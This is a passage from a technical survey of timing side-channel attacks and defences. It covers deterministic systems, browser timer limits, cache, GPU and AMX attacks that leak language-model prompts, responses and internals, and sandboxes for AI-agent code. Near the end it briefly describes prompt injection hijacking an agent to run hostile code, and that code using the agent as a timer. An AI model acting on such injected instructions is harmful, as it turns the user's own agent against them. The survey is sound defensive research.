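Aviram, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *Determinating Timing Channels in Compute Clouds*, proposed running a whole cloud this way. In Wray's terms, they wanted to remove every reference clock inside the cloud, whereas most defences try to hide the modulation of one clock. A customer hands a job and all its inputs to a gateway, the cloud computes a result that depends only on those inputs, and the gateway returns it. For a web application, the gateway can add the starting time to the inputs, so the program has the date but can't measure how long anything takes.

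Their operating system, Determinator, enforces the rule. Every process has a single thread and its own memory. A parent process gives each child a copy of its data and later collects the child's changes. It has to name the child it is waiting for, because the kernel offers no way to wait for whichever child finishes first. The parent can also limit how many instructions a child runs, so an endless loop can't block the parent forever.

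Determinator imitates shared memory for programs written to use it. Suppose *x* is 1 and *y* is 2, and one thread copies *y* into *x* while another copies *x* into *y*. On an ordinary computer, depending on the timing, both variables may end up as 1, both may end up as 2, or their values may swap. In Determinator, the values always swap because each thread works on its own copy of the old ones. A counting thread can't serve as a clock because its count stays in its own copy until the parent collects it. PhotoFinish, the race between two threads, also fails because the parent's code fixes the order in which it collects the two writes.

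The researchers compared Determinator with Linux on a 12-core AMD computer. Programs that computed for a long time between data exchanges ran nearly as fast as on Linux. On all 12 cores, a password cracker ran more than twice as fast as on Linux, probably because of a bottleneck in Linux. Programs whose threads frequently exchanged data slowed down more. The tests show that deterministic computation can be fast, but they don't show that it could support a real cloud service, because the prototype had no network connection or permanent storage.

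Aviram and colleagues also tried simply removing rdtsc and other fine timers from Linux and its applications. The Apache web server handled about 20 percent fewer requests under load, because the server and the kernel's network code use fine timers to estimate delays. Liu, Gao and Reiter made the cycle counter coarser instead of removing it, and web servers hardly slowed down. Software therefore seems to tolerate a coarser timer much better than a missing one.

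In the deterministic cloud, outsiders can still see how long each job takes. The gateway can limit what they learn from this by returning results only at fixed moments. If it returns them once a second and a job takes up to a minute, there are 60 possible moments, so the timing reveals at most log₂ 60, or about 5.9, bits per job. An attacker would need at least 44 jobs to extract a 256-bit key this way.

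### Unmodified software on an artificial clock

Determinator required programs to use its own interfaces, but *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (Wu and Ford, 2015) describes a hypervisor that runs ordinary Linux. Deterland intercepts rdtsc and returns the number of instructions the virtual machine has executed. A load takes one step on this clock whether the data comes from the cache or from main memory. Each virtual machine has only one virtual processor, so it can't run a counting thread either. The *Hacky Racers* race would still leave its result in the cache, but the loop that makes the result visible would take the same number of steps whether it ran slowly or quickly.

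Unlike Determinator's jobs, these virtual machines exchange data with the outside world while they run. Deterland divides their work into segments with a fixed number of instructions. It collects all requests from a segment and releases them together at the next tick of a real clock. Data from outside also enters only between segments. An outside observer therefore learns at most whether a segment finished in time for its tick, which is one bit per tick. With a tick every *T* seconds,

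maximum leak = 1/*T* bits per second,

or 1,000 bits a second with ticks 1 ms apart and 10 with ticks 100 ms apart. Unlike the VAX team's measured 10 bits a second, this is a limit on every attack that uses the timing of the output.

Wu and Ford compared Deterland with KVM.

| Kind of work | Cost with ticks 1 ms apart | Cost with longer intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Exact counting of instructions | about 30% | about 5% at 100 ms |
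| Network transfers | up to half the throughput | – |
| Databases | up to 60% of the throughput | MySQL unusable at 10 ms |
| Disk requests made one at a time | 10 times slower | almost a standstill above 10 ms |

Exact counting is slow because the processor can't stop after a chosen number of instructions. It overshoots by about 80 on average and by as many as 250, so Deterland stops the machine 250 instructions early and runs the rest one at a time. Disk requests are slow because each takes two to three intervals to go out and return. Most methods that network software uses to adjust its speed also failed because they rely on measured delays.

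Wu and Ford recommend a 1 ms tick for existing software. By counting the segments that missed their tick, they estimated the actual leak at around 100 bits a second, most of it harmless. That estimate is for ordinary programs, and an attacker could leak more by deliberately making segments miss their ticks. The remote Spectre attack on Cloudflare Workers leaked 12 bits a second, so the 1 ms tick's limit of 1,000 bits a second would not rule out an attack of that speed. A 100 ms tick would just about rule it out, but it would make many databases unusable. Although Deterland removes the clocks inside the machine, its owner still has to choose between leakage and delay, as users of fuzzy time do.

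In *Stop watch*, Li, Gao and Reiter (2014) describe StopWatch, a system that runs three copies of every virtual machine on three physical machines, placed so that no other virtual machine has copies alongside more than one of them. For each event, such as the arrival of a network packet, the system uses the middle of the three copies' times. Suppose the copies would see a packet after 10, 11 and 12 ms. If a victim next to the third copy delays it to 20 ms, the middle value is still 11 ms. If the victim is next to the first copy instead, the times become 20, 11 and 12 ms, and the middle value rises to 12 ms. A delay of up to 10 ms thus shrinks to 1 ms or disappears, but an attacker who can repeat the experiment may still detect it. Wu and Ford object that StopWatch sets no limit on the leak, because an attacker can gather information from several of the victim's virtual machines. The provider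 must also run every program three times.

### A web page that always measures the same duration

A browser can't treat a web page as a job with fixed inputs, because users click and servers respond while the page runs. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Deterministic Browser*, changed Firefox so that these events can't serve as clocks. In their prototype, DeterFox, a script's clock shows

*t* = *t*₀ + *n* · *u*,

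where *t*₀ is its starting time, *n* is the number of JavaScript operations executed since then, and *u* is a fixed amount of time per operation. Interpolation fails because every operation moves the clock by the same amount, however long it really takes.

Callbacks and other events need a second rule. Suppose a script loads a file from another website and counts callbacks that run every millisecond. DeterFox reserves a place in the page's event queue for the end of the download, say at 10 ms on the script's clock. If the file arrives early, the browser holds the event back until then. If the file is late, the browser stops the script's clock at 10 ms until it arrives. The script always counts the same number of callbacks, so the count doesn't reveal the file's size. Similarly, a page shouldn't be able to tell which of two other websites' responses came first, as it could in Van Goethem and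 colleagues' attack on HackerOne. Cao and colleagues did not test this, and attackers could still compare the responses from their own computers.

The researchers tested ten attacks on five browsers, and only DeterFox stopped all of them. In one attack, a script applied a graphics filter to a small or a large image and measured how long this took. This can reveal the contents of another website's image. The table gives the average of 20 measurements.

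| Browser | Small image | Large image |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 16.66 ms | 17.87 ms |
| Firefox | 17.01 ms | 50.35 ms |
| Tor Browser | 18.94 ms | 106.67 ms |
| Fuzzyfox | 109.09 ms | 114.54 ms |
| DeterFox | 192 ms | 192 ms |

The 192 ms pass only on the script's clock, so users don't wait that long. DeterFox's median slowdown was 0.63 percent in JavaScript speed tests and 0.1 percent in loading popular websites, much less than that of Fuzzyfox, which delays events in real time. A page does have to wait when one event is ready but the browser has reserved an earlier place for another, though this rarely happened on those sites. DeterFox failed 10,339 of the 878,556 checks in Mozilla's test suite, and unmodified Firefox failed 9,330.

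DeterFox controls only the order of events, and a thread that writes to shared memory produces no events. A browser of this kind would also have to withhold SharedArrayBuffer to stop a page from using a counting thread or PhotoFinish. Cao and colleagues also left out clocks on other computers, which they considered too coarse for a meaningful attack. They argued that a server's timestamp is out of date by the time the script receives it. But a server can time the page's messages itself without sending the time back, as in the later attack on Workers.

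In *JavaScript Zero*, Schwarz, Lipp and Gruss (2018) examined 11 attacks and sorted their requirements into five categories, including memory addresses, accurate timing, multithreading and shared data. Their browser extension, Chrome Zero, replaces the JavaScript functions that supply these with versions that first apply a policy. A policy can, for example, refuse a call or change its result. The extension does not try to make the browser deterministic. It blocked all 11 attacks and slowed the browser by 1.82 percent on average. On 24 of 25 popular websites, participants in a user study could not reliably tell whether it was switched on.

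Shusterman and colleagues later tested their attacks on Tor Browser, DeterFox and Chrome Zero, and none of the three completely stopped them. Chrome Zero works by replacing JavaScript functions, so it has nothing to replace on a page that measures the cache with only HTML and CSS.

### Leaving the clock and removing the signal

The opposite strategy lets a program read any clock but prevents other programs from affecting the delays it measures. Designers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with mathematical proofs of correctness, call this *time protection*, by analogy with memory protection, which keeps processes from reading each other's data.

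When programs take turns using a component, such as a core's first-level cache, the kernel clears it before the next program starts. Clearing takes longer if the previous program has changed a lot of data, so the delay could reveal how much it changed. To prevent this, the kernel always waits until the longest possible clearing time has passed. Programs on different cores use the last-level cache at the same time, so the kernel has to divide it between them.

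An operating system can keep programs apart in the cache by choosing which pages of memory each one gets, a method called *page colouring*. In a cache with 2,048 sets, an ordinary page fills 64 neighbouring sets, so pages fall into 32 groups, or colours, and pages of different colours never share a cache set. If the attacker gets 16 colours and the victim gets the other 16, Prime+Probe fails because the attacker's data can't displace the victim's. Flush+Reload fails if the two share no memory, including the kernel's own code, so seL4 can give each side a separate copy of the kernel. The attacker then has nothing to measure, so a counting thread, an amplifier or a remote timer doesn't help.

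This protection is complete only if the list of components is. Some processors keep internal records that no instruction clears. A kernel on ordinary hardware cannot divide the memory bus, so two programs on different cores could still communicate through it, as they could on the VAX. The method also does not separate scripts within one process. Cloudflare would have to give every script its own share of the cache, which is not practical with thousands of scripts on a machine.

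The other objection is that partitioning wastes hardware. A program that gets half the colours can use only half the cache and half the memory, even while the other program is idle. Suppose ten customers each need one core on average and four at their busiest. A provider that reserves hardware for each needs 40 cores, but one that lets them share might need only 16 if their busy periods rarely coincide. Aviram and colleagues argue that giving up this saving undermines the business model of the cloud. *Plugging Side-Channel Leaks with Timing Information Flow Control* (2012) makes the same point about reserving turns on a processor.

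Providers have therefore adopted the less resource-intensive parts of this approach, such as not running two customers' code on the same core at the same time, even though customers still share the last-level cache.

Developers can also remove the signal from their own programs with *constant-time code*, whose running time and memory accesses do not depend on secrets. A constant-time version of GnuPG's old routine multiplies for every key bit and discards the result if the bit was 0. Code that looks up values in a table can read the entire table every time. In the AES code that researchers often attack, one table covers 16 cache lines, so each lookup needs at least 16 loads instead of one. This is practical for a short encryption routine, but nobody can rewrite a whole browser that way. Constant-time code also doesn't stop Spectre from reading a key directly from memory, or a neural network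 from recognising a website by how busy the cache is.

### A timer that becomes coarse after a flush

A system can also provide precise time only when nobody seems to be attacking. A Flush+Reload attack times a load soon after flushing a line from the cache, but few ordinary programs need a precise time just after a flush. *FlushTime* (Ge and Zhang, 2023) uses this difference on ARM processors by making cache flushes and timer reads go through the Linux kernel. When any program flushes a line, the kernel sets the lowest 12 bits of the timer to zero for every program, which makes the timer's steps 4,096 times longer.

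The clock stays coarse until the computer has switched between programs a certain number of times. On Ge and Zhang's 96-core server, 96 switches were enough. Their explanation is that each switch clears the core's caches. That is doubtful, because processors don't normally clear their caches when they switch programs, although the next program's data may push out what was there.

In tests, the success rate of Flush+Reload on AES dropped to about one correct guess in 16, and that of a Spectre attack to about one in 256, both no better than chance. The system slowed down by 1.2 percent in a general Linux test and by 0.17 percent in a set of computing tasks. Reading the timer takes more than twice as long, but this hardly matters for most programs.

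FlushTime resists attacks that use flush instructions only if the attacker relies on the official timer, although Ge and Zhang claim that it resists all such attacks. They acknowledge that a counting thread gets around it, as does another Linux timing function. They also found that a measurement still leaks if it happens to cross one of the coarse clock's steps. An attacker could use edge thresholding to make it cross a step on purpose. Prime+Probe and Evict+Reload don't need the flush instruction, so they never trigger the defence. Ge and Zhang assume that the attacker can't build eviction sets, although Vila and colleagues had shown how to do so in 2018. Since all programs share one timer setting, any program can keep the clock coarse for everyone by flushing repeatedly.

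### Which protection for which price

Aweke and Austin say in *Øzone* that dividing caches and adding noise make timing attacks harder but do not eliminate the risk. The table compares what the defences stop, what they leave open and what drawbacks they have.

| Defence | Attacks it stops | Attacks it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinator | all timing inside a job, including counting threads and races | timing a whole job from outside | software has to use its interfaces |
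| Deterland | timing inside one virtual machine | one bit per tick to an outside observer | moderate for computation, high for disk requests |
| StopWatch | weakens signals from any single neighbour | attacks that combine many observations | three copies of every machine |
| DeterFox | interpolation, event clocks, JavaScript cache attacks | remote timers, shared memory | under 1% |
| Chrome Zero | 11 published JavaScript attacks | attacks without JavaScript | 1.82% |
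| Time protection | cache attacks with any clock | the memory bus, scripts in one process | idle cache and memory |
| Constant-time code | key recovery by timing that code | Spectre, website recognition | careful rewriting |
| FlushTime | Flush+Reload with the official timer | eviction, counting threads | 0.17% to 1.2% |

Removing the clock protects against delays that nobody has discovered yet, since it doesn't matter which component causes them. But it works only against observers the platform controls, and programs on the internet always have observers elsewhere. Removing the signal works against every observer, but only for the components on the designers' list. The deterministic systems suit long computations with little outside contact, such as scientific simulations, while time protection suits machines that run a few programs whose needs are known in advance.

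For browsers and busy clouds, coarse clocks remain attractive because they cost little and existing software keeps working. They can also slow attacks considerably. When Cao and colleagues sent data through the cache between two parts of a web page, the receiver in Tor Browser and Fuzzyfox could distinguish one bit after two minutes. At that speed, sending a 256-bit login token would take about eight and a half hours. If *r* is the speed of the leak, *L* the time for which a secret stays valid and *S* its length in bits, an attacker can't obtain the whole secret in time as long as

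*r* · *L* < *S*.

A token that expires after an hour is safe from a channel that carries one bit every two minutes, because only 30 bits leak before it expires. The attack on Workers would obtain the same token long before then.

The rate *r* is hard to know. Cao and colleagues did not try to make their channel fast, and later amplifiers, including the one used against Workers, show how much speed a determined attacker can gain. An attacker who shares several machines or cores with the victim can also multiply the rate by the number shared, as the 2012 paper on information flow control points out. A slow attack gives the platform time to detect it, but Aviram and colleagues note that timing attacks leave no trace and that providers have little incentive to look for them. Cloudflare did run a detector, but it missed the faster attack.

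## Timing attacks on AI models and the hardware that runs them

Coarse clocks slow an attack on an AI model only if the attacker has to use them. A program on the same machine as the model depends on the clocks it can read or build there. Code on a graphics processor (GPU) may have no official timer but can often build one. Someone who sends questions to a model over the internet, or watches another person's encrypted traffic, can use any ordinary clock.

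### A table lookup for every token

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a number, which the model first uses to find a row in its *embedding table*, which holds the numerical form of every token. In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this lookup to eavesdrop on models that people run on their own computers, often because they don't want to send private text to a cloud company.

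The weakness is the same as in the old AES code, where the secret determines which part of a table enters the cache. If each row holds *D* numbers of *b* bytes, the row for token *i* begins at

start of the table + *i* · *D* · *b*.

A row of 4,096 two-byte numbers takes up 8,192 bytes, or 128 cache lines. An attacker who finds a line from row *i* in the cache can conclude that the model has just processed token *i*. This reveals the response as well as the prompt, because a model generates one token at a time and feeds each new token back in to produce the next. Most local software runs the lookup on the main processor, even when the rest of the model runs on a GPU.

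The attacker needs a spy program on the victim's computer, perhaps inside a harmless-looking application, but it needs no special privileges. The program opens the model file for reading and maps it into its own memory. The victim's software usually maps the same file, so the operating system keeps a single copy for both, and the spy program can use Flush+Reload on the table.

On a recent Intel processor, the standard version of the attack produced 5.6 million false hits a second. The spy program kept a list of addresses to test, and the processor treated the entries as addresses and fetched the data stored there in advance. The researchers solved this by storing each address as its distance from the lowest one.

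The timing of the hits helps put the tokens in order. The model reads the whole prompt at once, which causes a burst of hits in scrambled order. The response tokens then follow at regular intervals, about 10 ms apart in one test. A gap twice as long suggests the spy missed a token, and a hit that breaks the rhythm is probably false. Gao and colleagues trained one language model to correct the response in this way, and another to put the prompt's tokens in order using the response as context. They trained both on simulated traces, so an attacker would not need access to the victim's system.

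They tested five models with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. The table compares the recovered text with the original. The character score falls with each letter that would have to change to match the original, and a separate language model produces the meaning score.

| Recovered text | Similarity in characters | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Responses, average | 94.8% | 98.7% |
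| Prompts, average | 82.7% | 98.0% |
| Prompts of about 180 to 210 tokens | 32% to 34% | 92% to 95% |

The meaning scores for prompts overstate how informative the cache traces were. In a separate test, the researchers reconstructed prompts from the recovered responses alone and still got a meaning score of 91.5 percent, compared with 96.9 percent when they also used the tokens that the spy had detected in the prompts. A response often repeats or implies the question, so even a rough guess scores well. The results for responses are stronger evidence of a leak, because the character score fell by only about 10 percentage points when the researchers removed the correcting model and simply joined the detected tokens.

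The attack worked against all ten programs tested when the model ran on the main processor, and against nine when it used a GPU. The exception, Hugging Face's Transformers library, did the lookup on the GPU as well. All the tests used Intel desktop processors.

The spy used rdtsc as its clock. If it had only a coarse clock, that would be a serious obstacle. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, the spy must make 32,768 hit-or-miss decisions in each pass over the table. At 100 ns each, a pass takes about 3 ms, less than the time between two response tokens. With a 100 µs clock and Purnal and colleagues' improved tree loop, each decision could take up to 180 µs and a pass almost six seconds, during which the model would produce hundreds of tokens. A native program can avoid this problem by starting a counting thread to use as a clock. A web page could do so too if it turned on cross-origin isolation,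 but it can't open the model file or flush a cache line.

Gao and colleagues therefore suggest restricting the shared memory instead. If the victim's software stops mapping the file, loading takes 17 percent longer, and running two or more copies of the model takes nearly 32 percent more memory. They prefer to let only approved programs share the file's memory. They reported the problem to the software's developers and said the two groups were working on it together.

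*Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes an attack on a later step, in which the software uses a *decode table* to turn the response's token numbers back into text. The attacker uses Flush+Reload to detect when decoding happens and Prime+Probe to record which cache sets the table lookup touches. A clustering method and a language model then reconstruct the text from the noisy records. Decoding is part of the default software for running models, so the attack doesn't depend on how the victim set up the embedding lookup. Prime+Probe needs no shared copy of the table, so restricting access to the model file would not be enough to stop the attack. An earlier study, *Spill the Beans*, also used processor caches to leak tokens from language models.

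### Delays from a matrix unit that powers down

Cache attacks on a model recover text, but the timing of its calculations can also reveal its internal decisions. Recent Intel server processors have a unit called Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX) that multiplies matrices, an operation that AI models perform constantly. When the unit is idle, the processor gradually switches parts of it off to save power. Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found in *GATEBLEED* that this undocumented feature produces five distinct speeds. A multiplication takes about 50 cycles if the unit is fully on, and about 600, 6,000, 9,000 or 20,000 cycles after progressively longer idle periods. At two cycles per nanosecond, 20,000 cycles is 10 µs, about a hundred times as long as a cache miss.

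To spy on a model, an attacker runs a program on the same processor core. The program lets the unit power down, makes the model process an input, and then times its own multiplication. If the multiplication is fast, the model has used the unit recently. The two programs only have to take turns on the core, so a rule against running two customers on it at once would not prevent the attack. The delay also appears inside SGX enclaves.

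The method detects when a model last did matrix work, so it can reveal information only if that timing depends on the input. The timing can depend on the input in a *mixture-of-experts* model, which contains several smaller networks, called experts, and chooses some of them for each token. It can also do so in an *early-exit* model, which skips its remaining layers once it is confident of the answer. Models tend to be more confident about material from their training data, so an early exit can suggest that a particular text was in that data.

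Kalyanapu and colleagues built small models to test this.

| Model | What the attacker tried to learn | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with 24 layers and at most 16 | which expert the model used | 100% |
| Experts with 24 and 19 layers | which expert the model used | 90% |
| Experts with 24 and 21 layers | which expert the model used | 69% |
| Experts with 24 and 22 layers | which expert the model used | 46% |
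| Six-layer image classifier | whether the model stopped early | 99.72% |
| 24-layer early-exit language model | whether the input was in the training data | 81% |

The mixture-of-experts model had only two experts, and the researchers trained it on 784 sentences. The results depend on the experts being very different in size. When they differed by only two layers, the attacker did no better than guessing, so the test gives little reason to expect the attack to distinguish experts of equal size.

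The training-data result is also weaker evidence when few of the candidate texts are in the training data. The attack correctly identified 78 percent of the texts in the training data and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the texts outside it. If someone checked 1,000 texts of which 10 were in the training data, the attack would find about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 158 others. A flag could justify a closer look at a text but would not prove that a company had used it.

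The researchers estimate that a platform would have to coarsen its clock to 10 µs to hide the delays, which they describe as far coarser than real systems use. Chrome's clock on ordinary pages is already ten times coarser than that, although web pages can't use AMX at present. The estimate is also too low. A 10 µs delay always crosses a tick of a 10 µs clock, so a single reading would reveal it. Even with a 100 µs clock, the delay crosses a tick in one trial out of ten if the starting times are random. After 30 trials, the attacker would have about a 96 percent chance of having seen at least one crossing, compared with less than 1 percent if the unit had been fully on. The smaller differences would take more trials, but not the tens of thousands needed to detect a cache miss. The attacker must be able to repeat the same input and let the unit power down each time.

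The unit can also amplify small timing differences. A program waits until just before the unit enters a slower state, runs the operation it wants to time, and then starts a multiplication. If a cache miss makes the operation take 200 cycles longer, the unit enters the slower state and the multiplication takes about 11,000 cycles longer. Three research systems for detecting such attacks recognised the *Hacky Racers* amplifier at least 90 percent of the time but *GATEBLEED* at most 10 percent of the time, because *GATEBLEED* uses very few instructions and doesn't disturb the cache.

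Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 Lenovo released a firmware update against the most serious variants. Keeping the unit fully on would remove the differences but increase power use by up to 12 percent. Its slowest state would avoid the extra power use but make programs up to 35 percent slower. The researchers recommend resetting the unit whenever the core switches between programs. At fewer than 10 switches a second, this increases power use and slows programs by less than 2 percent, but at 1,000 switches a second it slows them by about 30 percent.

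### Graphics processors without official timers

Larger models usually run on GPUs. Browsers now let web pages use the GPU for general calculations through a standard called *WebGPU*, for example to run a game or a language model inside the page. Because its designers knew about timing attacks, they made GPU timestamps optional and limited the sharing of memory, as browser makers had done with SharedArrayBuffer.

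In *Generic and Automated Drive-by GPU Cache Attacks from the Browser*, Giner, Czerny and colleagues built a counting thread inside a *shader*, a small program that runs on the GPU. This was harder than on an ordinary processor for two reasons. GPU threads in the same group may execute their instructions in lockstep, which would stop the counter from advancing during another thread's measurement, so the researchers put each thread in a separate group. The GPU's small caches also don't share updates automatically, so another thread might never see the count change. The shader therefore used *atomic* operations, which go directly to the large cache that the whole GPU shares.

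The researchers could use the clock to distinguish cache hits from misses on all 11 desktop GPUs they tested. On one NVIDIA card, 98 percent of hits took no more than 95 counts and 95 percent of misses took at least 119. The gap on the AMD cards was much narrower, at 9 and 11 counts. The researchers say that removing atomic operations from WebGPU would stop this clock, but legitimate programs use these operations to coordinate their threads.

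With this clock, a web page could build eviction sets on most of the NVIDIA cards, typically in 2 to 14 minutes. The method failed on both AMD cards and on NVIDIA's RTX 4090, which has a very large cache. The researchers then tried three attacks:

- When the computer redraws part of the screen, the new image pushes much of the old data out of the GPU's cache. A page used this to detect the moments at which a user pressed keys, with F1 scores of 82 to 98 percent on NVIDIA cards. It didn't detect which keys they were, but the intervals between them can help an attacker guess a password.
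- A page recovered a complete AES key in six minutes from a service that encrypted data on the same GPU.
- An ordinary program sent data to a page through the cache at up to 10.9 kilobytes a second.

These attacks show that a page can observe other programs' work on the GPU, though none of them targeted an AI model. The visitor only has to keep the page open for several minutes. In *WebGPU-SPY* (Ferguson, 2024), a page on a computer with an Intel integrated GPU also made its own timer from the GPU's hardware and identified visits to 100 popular websites with 90 percent precision.

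Giner proposed that browsers ask for permission before a page uses the GPU, as they do for cameras and microphones. According to SecurityWeek, the Chromium team replied that asking users to make decisions they don't understand adds friction without making them safer. The researchers said that none of the other companies planned to act either.

A clock can be misleading on a GPU even if the program has permission to read it, because the processor often changes speed. On NVIDIA's RTX 3080, a cache hit takes about 530 cycles at full speed, and a miss takes about as many at a quarter of that speed. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Invalidate+Compare*, avoid the problem by checking a stored value instead of a duration, as in timerless probing on ordinary processors. They use an instruction called discard, which removes a line from the GPU's shared cache without saving changes to memory. In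 its simplest form, the attack has four steps:

1. The attacker changes a value from 0 to 1. The new value is in the cache, but memory still holds 0.
2. The victim uses the GPU. If its data pushes the attacker's line out of the cache, the GPU first saves the 1 to memory.
3. The attacker discards the line.
4. The attacker reads the value again. A 1 means that the victim used this cache set, and a 0 means that it didn't.

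Programs on a GPU normally take turns, and a victim usually touches nearly every cache set during its turn, so checking only whether it used a set would reveal almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues instead changed seven values in each set and counted how many, from 0 to 7, the victim had pushed out. They could also detect the end of the victim's turn without a clock, because the GPU clears its small caches at every switch. One part of the GPU keeps increasing a number, and the attacker's other threads read old copies of it until a switch clears them, so reading a new number shows that the turn has ended.

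The researchers used the scores to identify websites and recover what a user typed on a virtual keyboard. They could prepare the eviction sets in advance on another card of the same model, because the cards have the same memory layout and NVIDIA's driver allocates memory in a predictable order. The attack needs a native program and a GPU from NVIDIA's Ampere or Ada Lovelace generation. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings.

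Gao and colleagues suggest that Invalidate+Compare might extend their attack to models that look up tokens on the GPU. But many rows of the embedding table share each cache set, so an attacker would have to use context to choose among many possible tokens.

Two studies examine GPUs shared by several customers or programs. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (2026) exploits the pattern in which programs take turns. It reconstructed neural networks with an average F1 score of 94.40 percent, which fell to 73.74 percent with noise, and identified websites in Chrome with 92.84 percent accuracy. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) found a side channel in an NVIDIA feature that divides a data-centre GPU into separate instances, each with its own part of the cache. NVIDIA's confidential-computing technology builds on this division, and time protection relies on the same kind of division in ordinary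 processors.

### An observer with an ordinary clock

Restricting the clocks in a sandbox doesn't stop someone from timing a model from outside, because they don't need to run code on the model's machine.

One target is *prompt caching*. Companies that offer language models often store the calculations for a prompt and reuse them if the same text arrives again, which makes the response faster. If customers share this cache, an attacker can guess a prompt, send it and time the response. A fast response suggests that another customer recently sent the same text. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, developed statistical tests for such differences and found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared cached prompts among all their users.

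Showing that a provider shares its cache among customers is easier than discovering what a particular person wrote. To test for sharing, one account can send many different prompts, and a second account can resend them and compare their response times with those of new prompts. A spy has to guess the victim's text, and each guess enters the cache, just as a timed load brings a line into a processor's cache. A second attempt with the same text will be fast whether or not the victim sent it, so the spy can't repeat the measurement to average out noise until the provider discards the stored copy. Providers can prevent the leak by giving each customer a separate cache, but their servers then have to repeat the work on any text that many customers send.

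The timing also gave Gu and colleagues evidence about the design of an OpenAI *embedding model*, which turns a text into a list of numbers that programs can use for searching. The evidence suggested that it is a *decoder-only* Transformer, which the public had not known. A model of this type processes each token using only the tokens before it, so its calculations for the beginning of a text remain valid if the ending changes, whereas a model that also uses later tokens would have to redo them.

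The power-saving delays in Intel's matrix unit are also visible in the total response time. In Kalyanapu and colleagues' early-exit test, the processing times for a text from the training data and a new text differed by about 500,000 cycles, or 0.25 ms. Random variation over a single connection on their busy university network was only about 30,000 cycles. They also used the unit in a Spectre attack over this network, without running their own code on the server. The attack leaked one bit every 15 seconds, so a 256-bit token would take a little over an hour. NetSpectre's original method could not reliably leak even one byte. Like NetSpectre, the attack works only if the server's software contains a suitable weakness.

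An eavesdropper on the network can learn about a conversation without contacting the model. Chat services usually send a response in small pieces as the model generates it. Encryption hides the words, but not the size of each packet or the time between packets. Weiss and colleagues had already shown that packet sizes can reveal the length of each token. *Whisper Leak* (2025), a study from Microsoft, instead uses the whole sequence of sizes and intervals to identify the topic of the user's question. It doesn't try to reconstruct the response, so it also works when a provider obscures individual token lengths by putting several tokens into one packet.

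Providers can reduce this leak by controlling when data leaves the server, as the gateway in Aviram and colleagues' deterministic cloud does. For example, a server could send a fixed-size packet every 100 ms, containing whatever tokens are ready and padded with meaningless data. An eavesdropper would then learn only the number of packets, which gives at most about 9.2 bits of information if responses can last up to a minute. That is far too little to reconstruct a text, but it might help identify a topic whose answers are unusually long or short. To hide the length as well, the server would have to keep sending packets after the response ended.

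## Sandboxes for code written by AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out, often by writing and running a command or script. This code may run without anyone having read it. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) lists shell commands that the model proposes, scripts from package registries, build steps and third-party plugins, and estimates that a single task may run such code dozens of times a minute. The code can be hostile even if the model's makers are not, for example after a *prompt injection*, in which instructions hidden in a file or web page take control of the agent.

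At that pace, start-up time matters. Wang and Zheng put it at about 300 ms for a Docker container, 200 ms for gVisor, 100 ms for Firecracker and 6 ms for their own tool, Sandlock. At 30 commands a minute, a developer would wait 9 seconds of every minute for Docker and 0.2 seconds for Sandlock.

Many people run AI coding agents without a sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports a survey of 80 people. Of the 68 who used AI coding agents, fewer than 40 percent ran them in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited the respondents largely through his own contacts and treats the result as anecdotal. Without a sandbox, an agent's code can read the same files and clocks as any other program the user starts.

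### Four kinds of sandbox and the clocks they leave open

A *language runtime* runs scripts and controls which operations they can perform. Examples include V8 isolates, which Cloudflare Workers uses, and WebAssembly runtimes.

A *restricted process* is an ordinary program that the operating system's kernel blocks from using certain files, network destinations and *system calls* (requests that programs make to the kernel). A container also gives the program its own view of files, processes and the network, but all containers on a machine share the same kernel.

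gVisor adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. This kernel, the Sentry, answers the application's system calls itself and may make only a small set of calls to the real one.

The last kind is a small virtual machine, or *microVM*, with its own Linux kernel. Amazon built Firecracker to run microVMs for its Lambda service. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) report in *Firecracker* that a microVM starts running its application in less than 125 ms and adds less than 5 MB of memory overhead.

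Of the 22 agent sandboxes that Prasakis lists, 12 give the agent its own kernel, 7 share the host's kernel, 1 is a language runtime and 2 combine methods. He compiled the list to compare microVMs, so they are probably overrepresented. The sandboxes that come with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's, Codex, do not use microVMs, while hosted services such as E2B and Vercel Sandbox use Firecracker microVMs.

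The table shows what each kind normally leaves open.

| Sandbox | Cycle counter | Threads with shared memory | Network messages | Shared with other tenants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 isolates on Cloudflare Workers | no | no | yes | process, cores, caches, memory |
| WebAssembly runtime | no | if the host program offers them | if the host program offers them | often the process, and all hardware |
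| Restricted process (Sandlock) | yes | yes | to approved destinations | kernel, cores, caches, memory |
| Container | yes | yes | yes | kernel, file cache, cores, caches, memory |
| gVisor | yes | yes | yes | host kernel, cores, caches, memory, sometimes mapped files |
| Firecracker | yes | with two or more virtual processors | if the host connects it | host kernel, cores in turn, last-level cache, memory |

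Cloudflare documents its restrictions on clocks. The entries for the other sandboxes are partly inferred from how those sandboxes work. Native code reads the cycle counter with an instruction, not a system call, so neither a system-call filter nor the Sentry detects the read. The remote timer used against Workers, which ran in Cloudflare's own container sandbox, read the time this way. Firecracker's change log mentions saving a cycle-counter value for each virtual processor, which suggests that its virtual machines have the counter too.

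Sandlock limits how many processes a program can start, but the limit doesn't apply to threads, including a counting thread. A Firecracker host chooses how many processors a virtual machine has. If the machine has only one, two threads have to take turns, so a counting thread stops counting while the other thread measures.

The table leaves out one observer of an agent sandbox, the agent program outside it. This program starts each command and waits for its output, so it can measure how long the command took. Hostile code can use it as a remote timer even without a network connection, provided that the code also controls the agent or the agent records the durations. The timer is coarse, but native amplifiers can stretch the delay from a single cache miss to hundreds of milliseconds.

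### What gVisor and Firecracker promise

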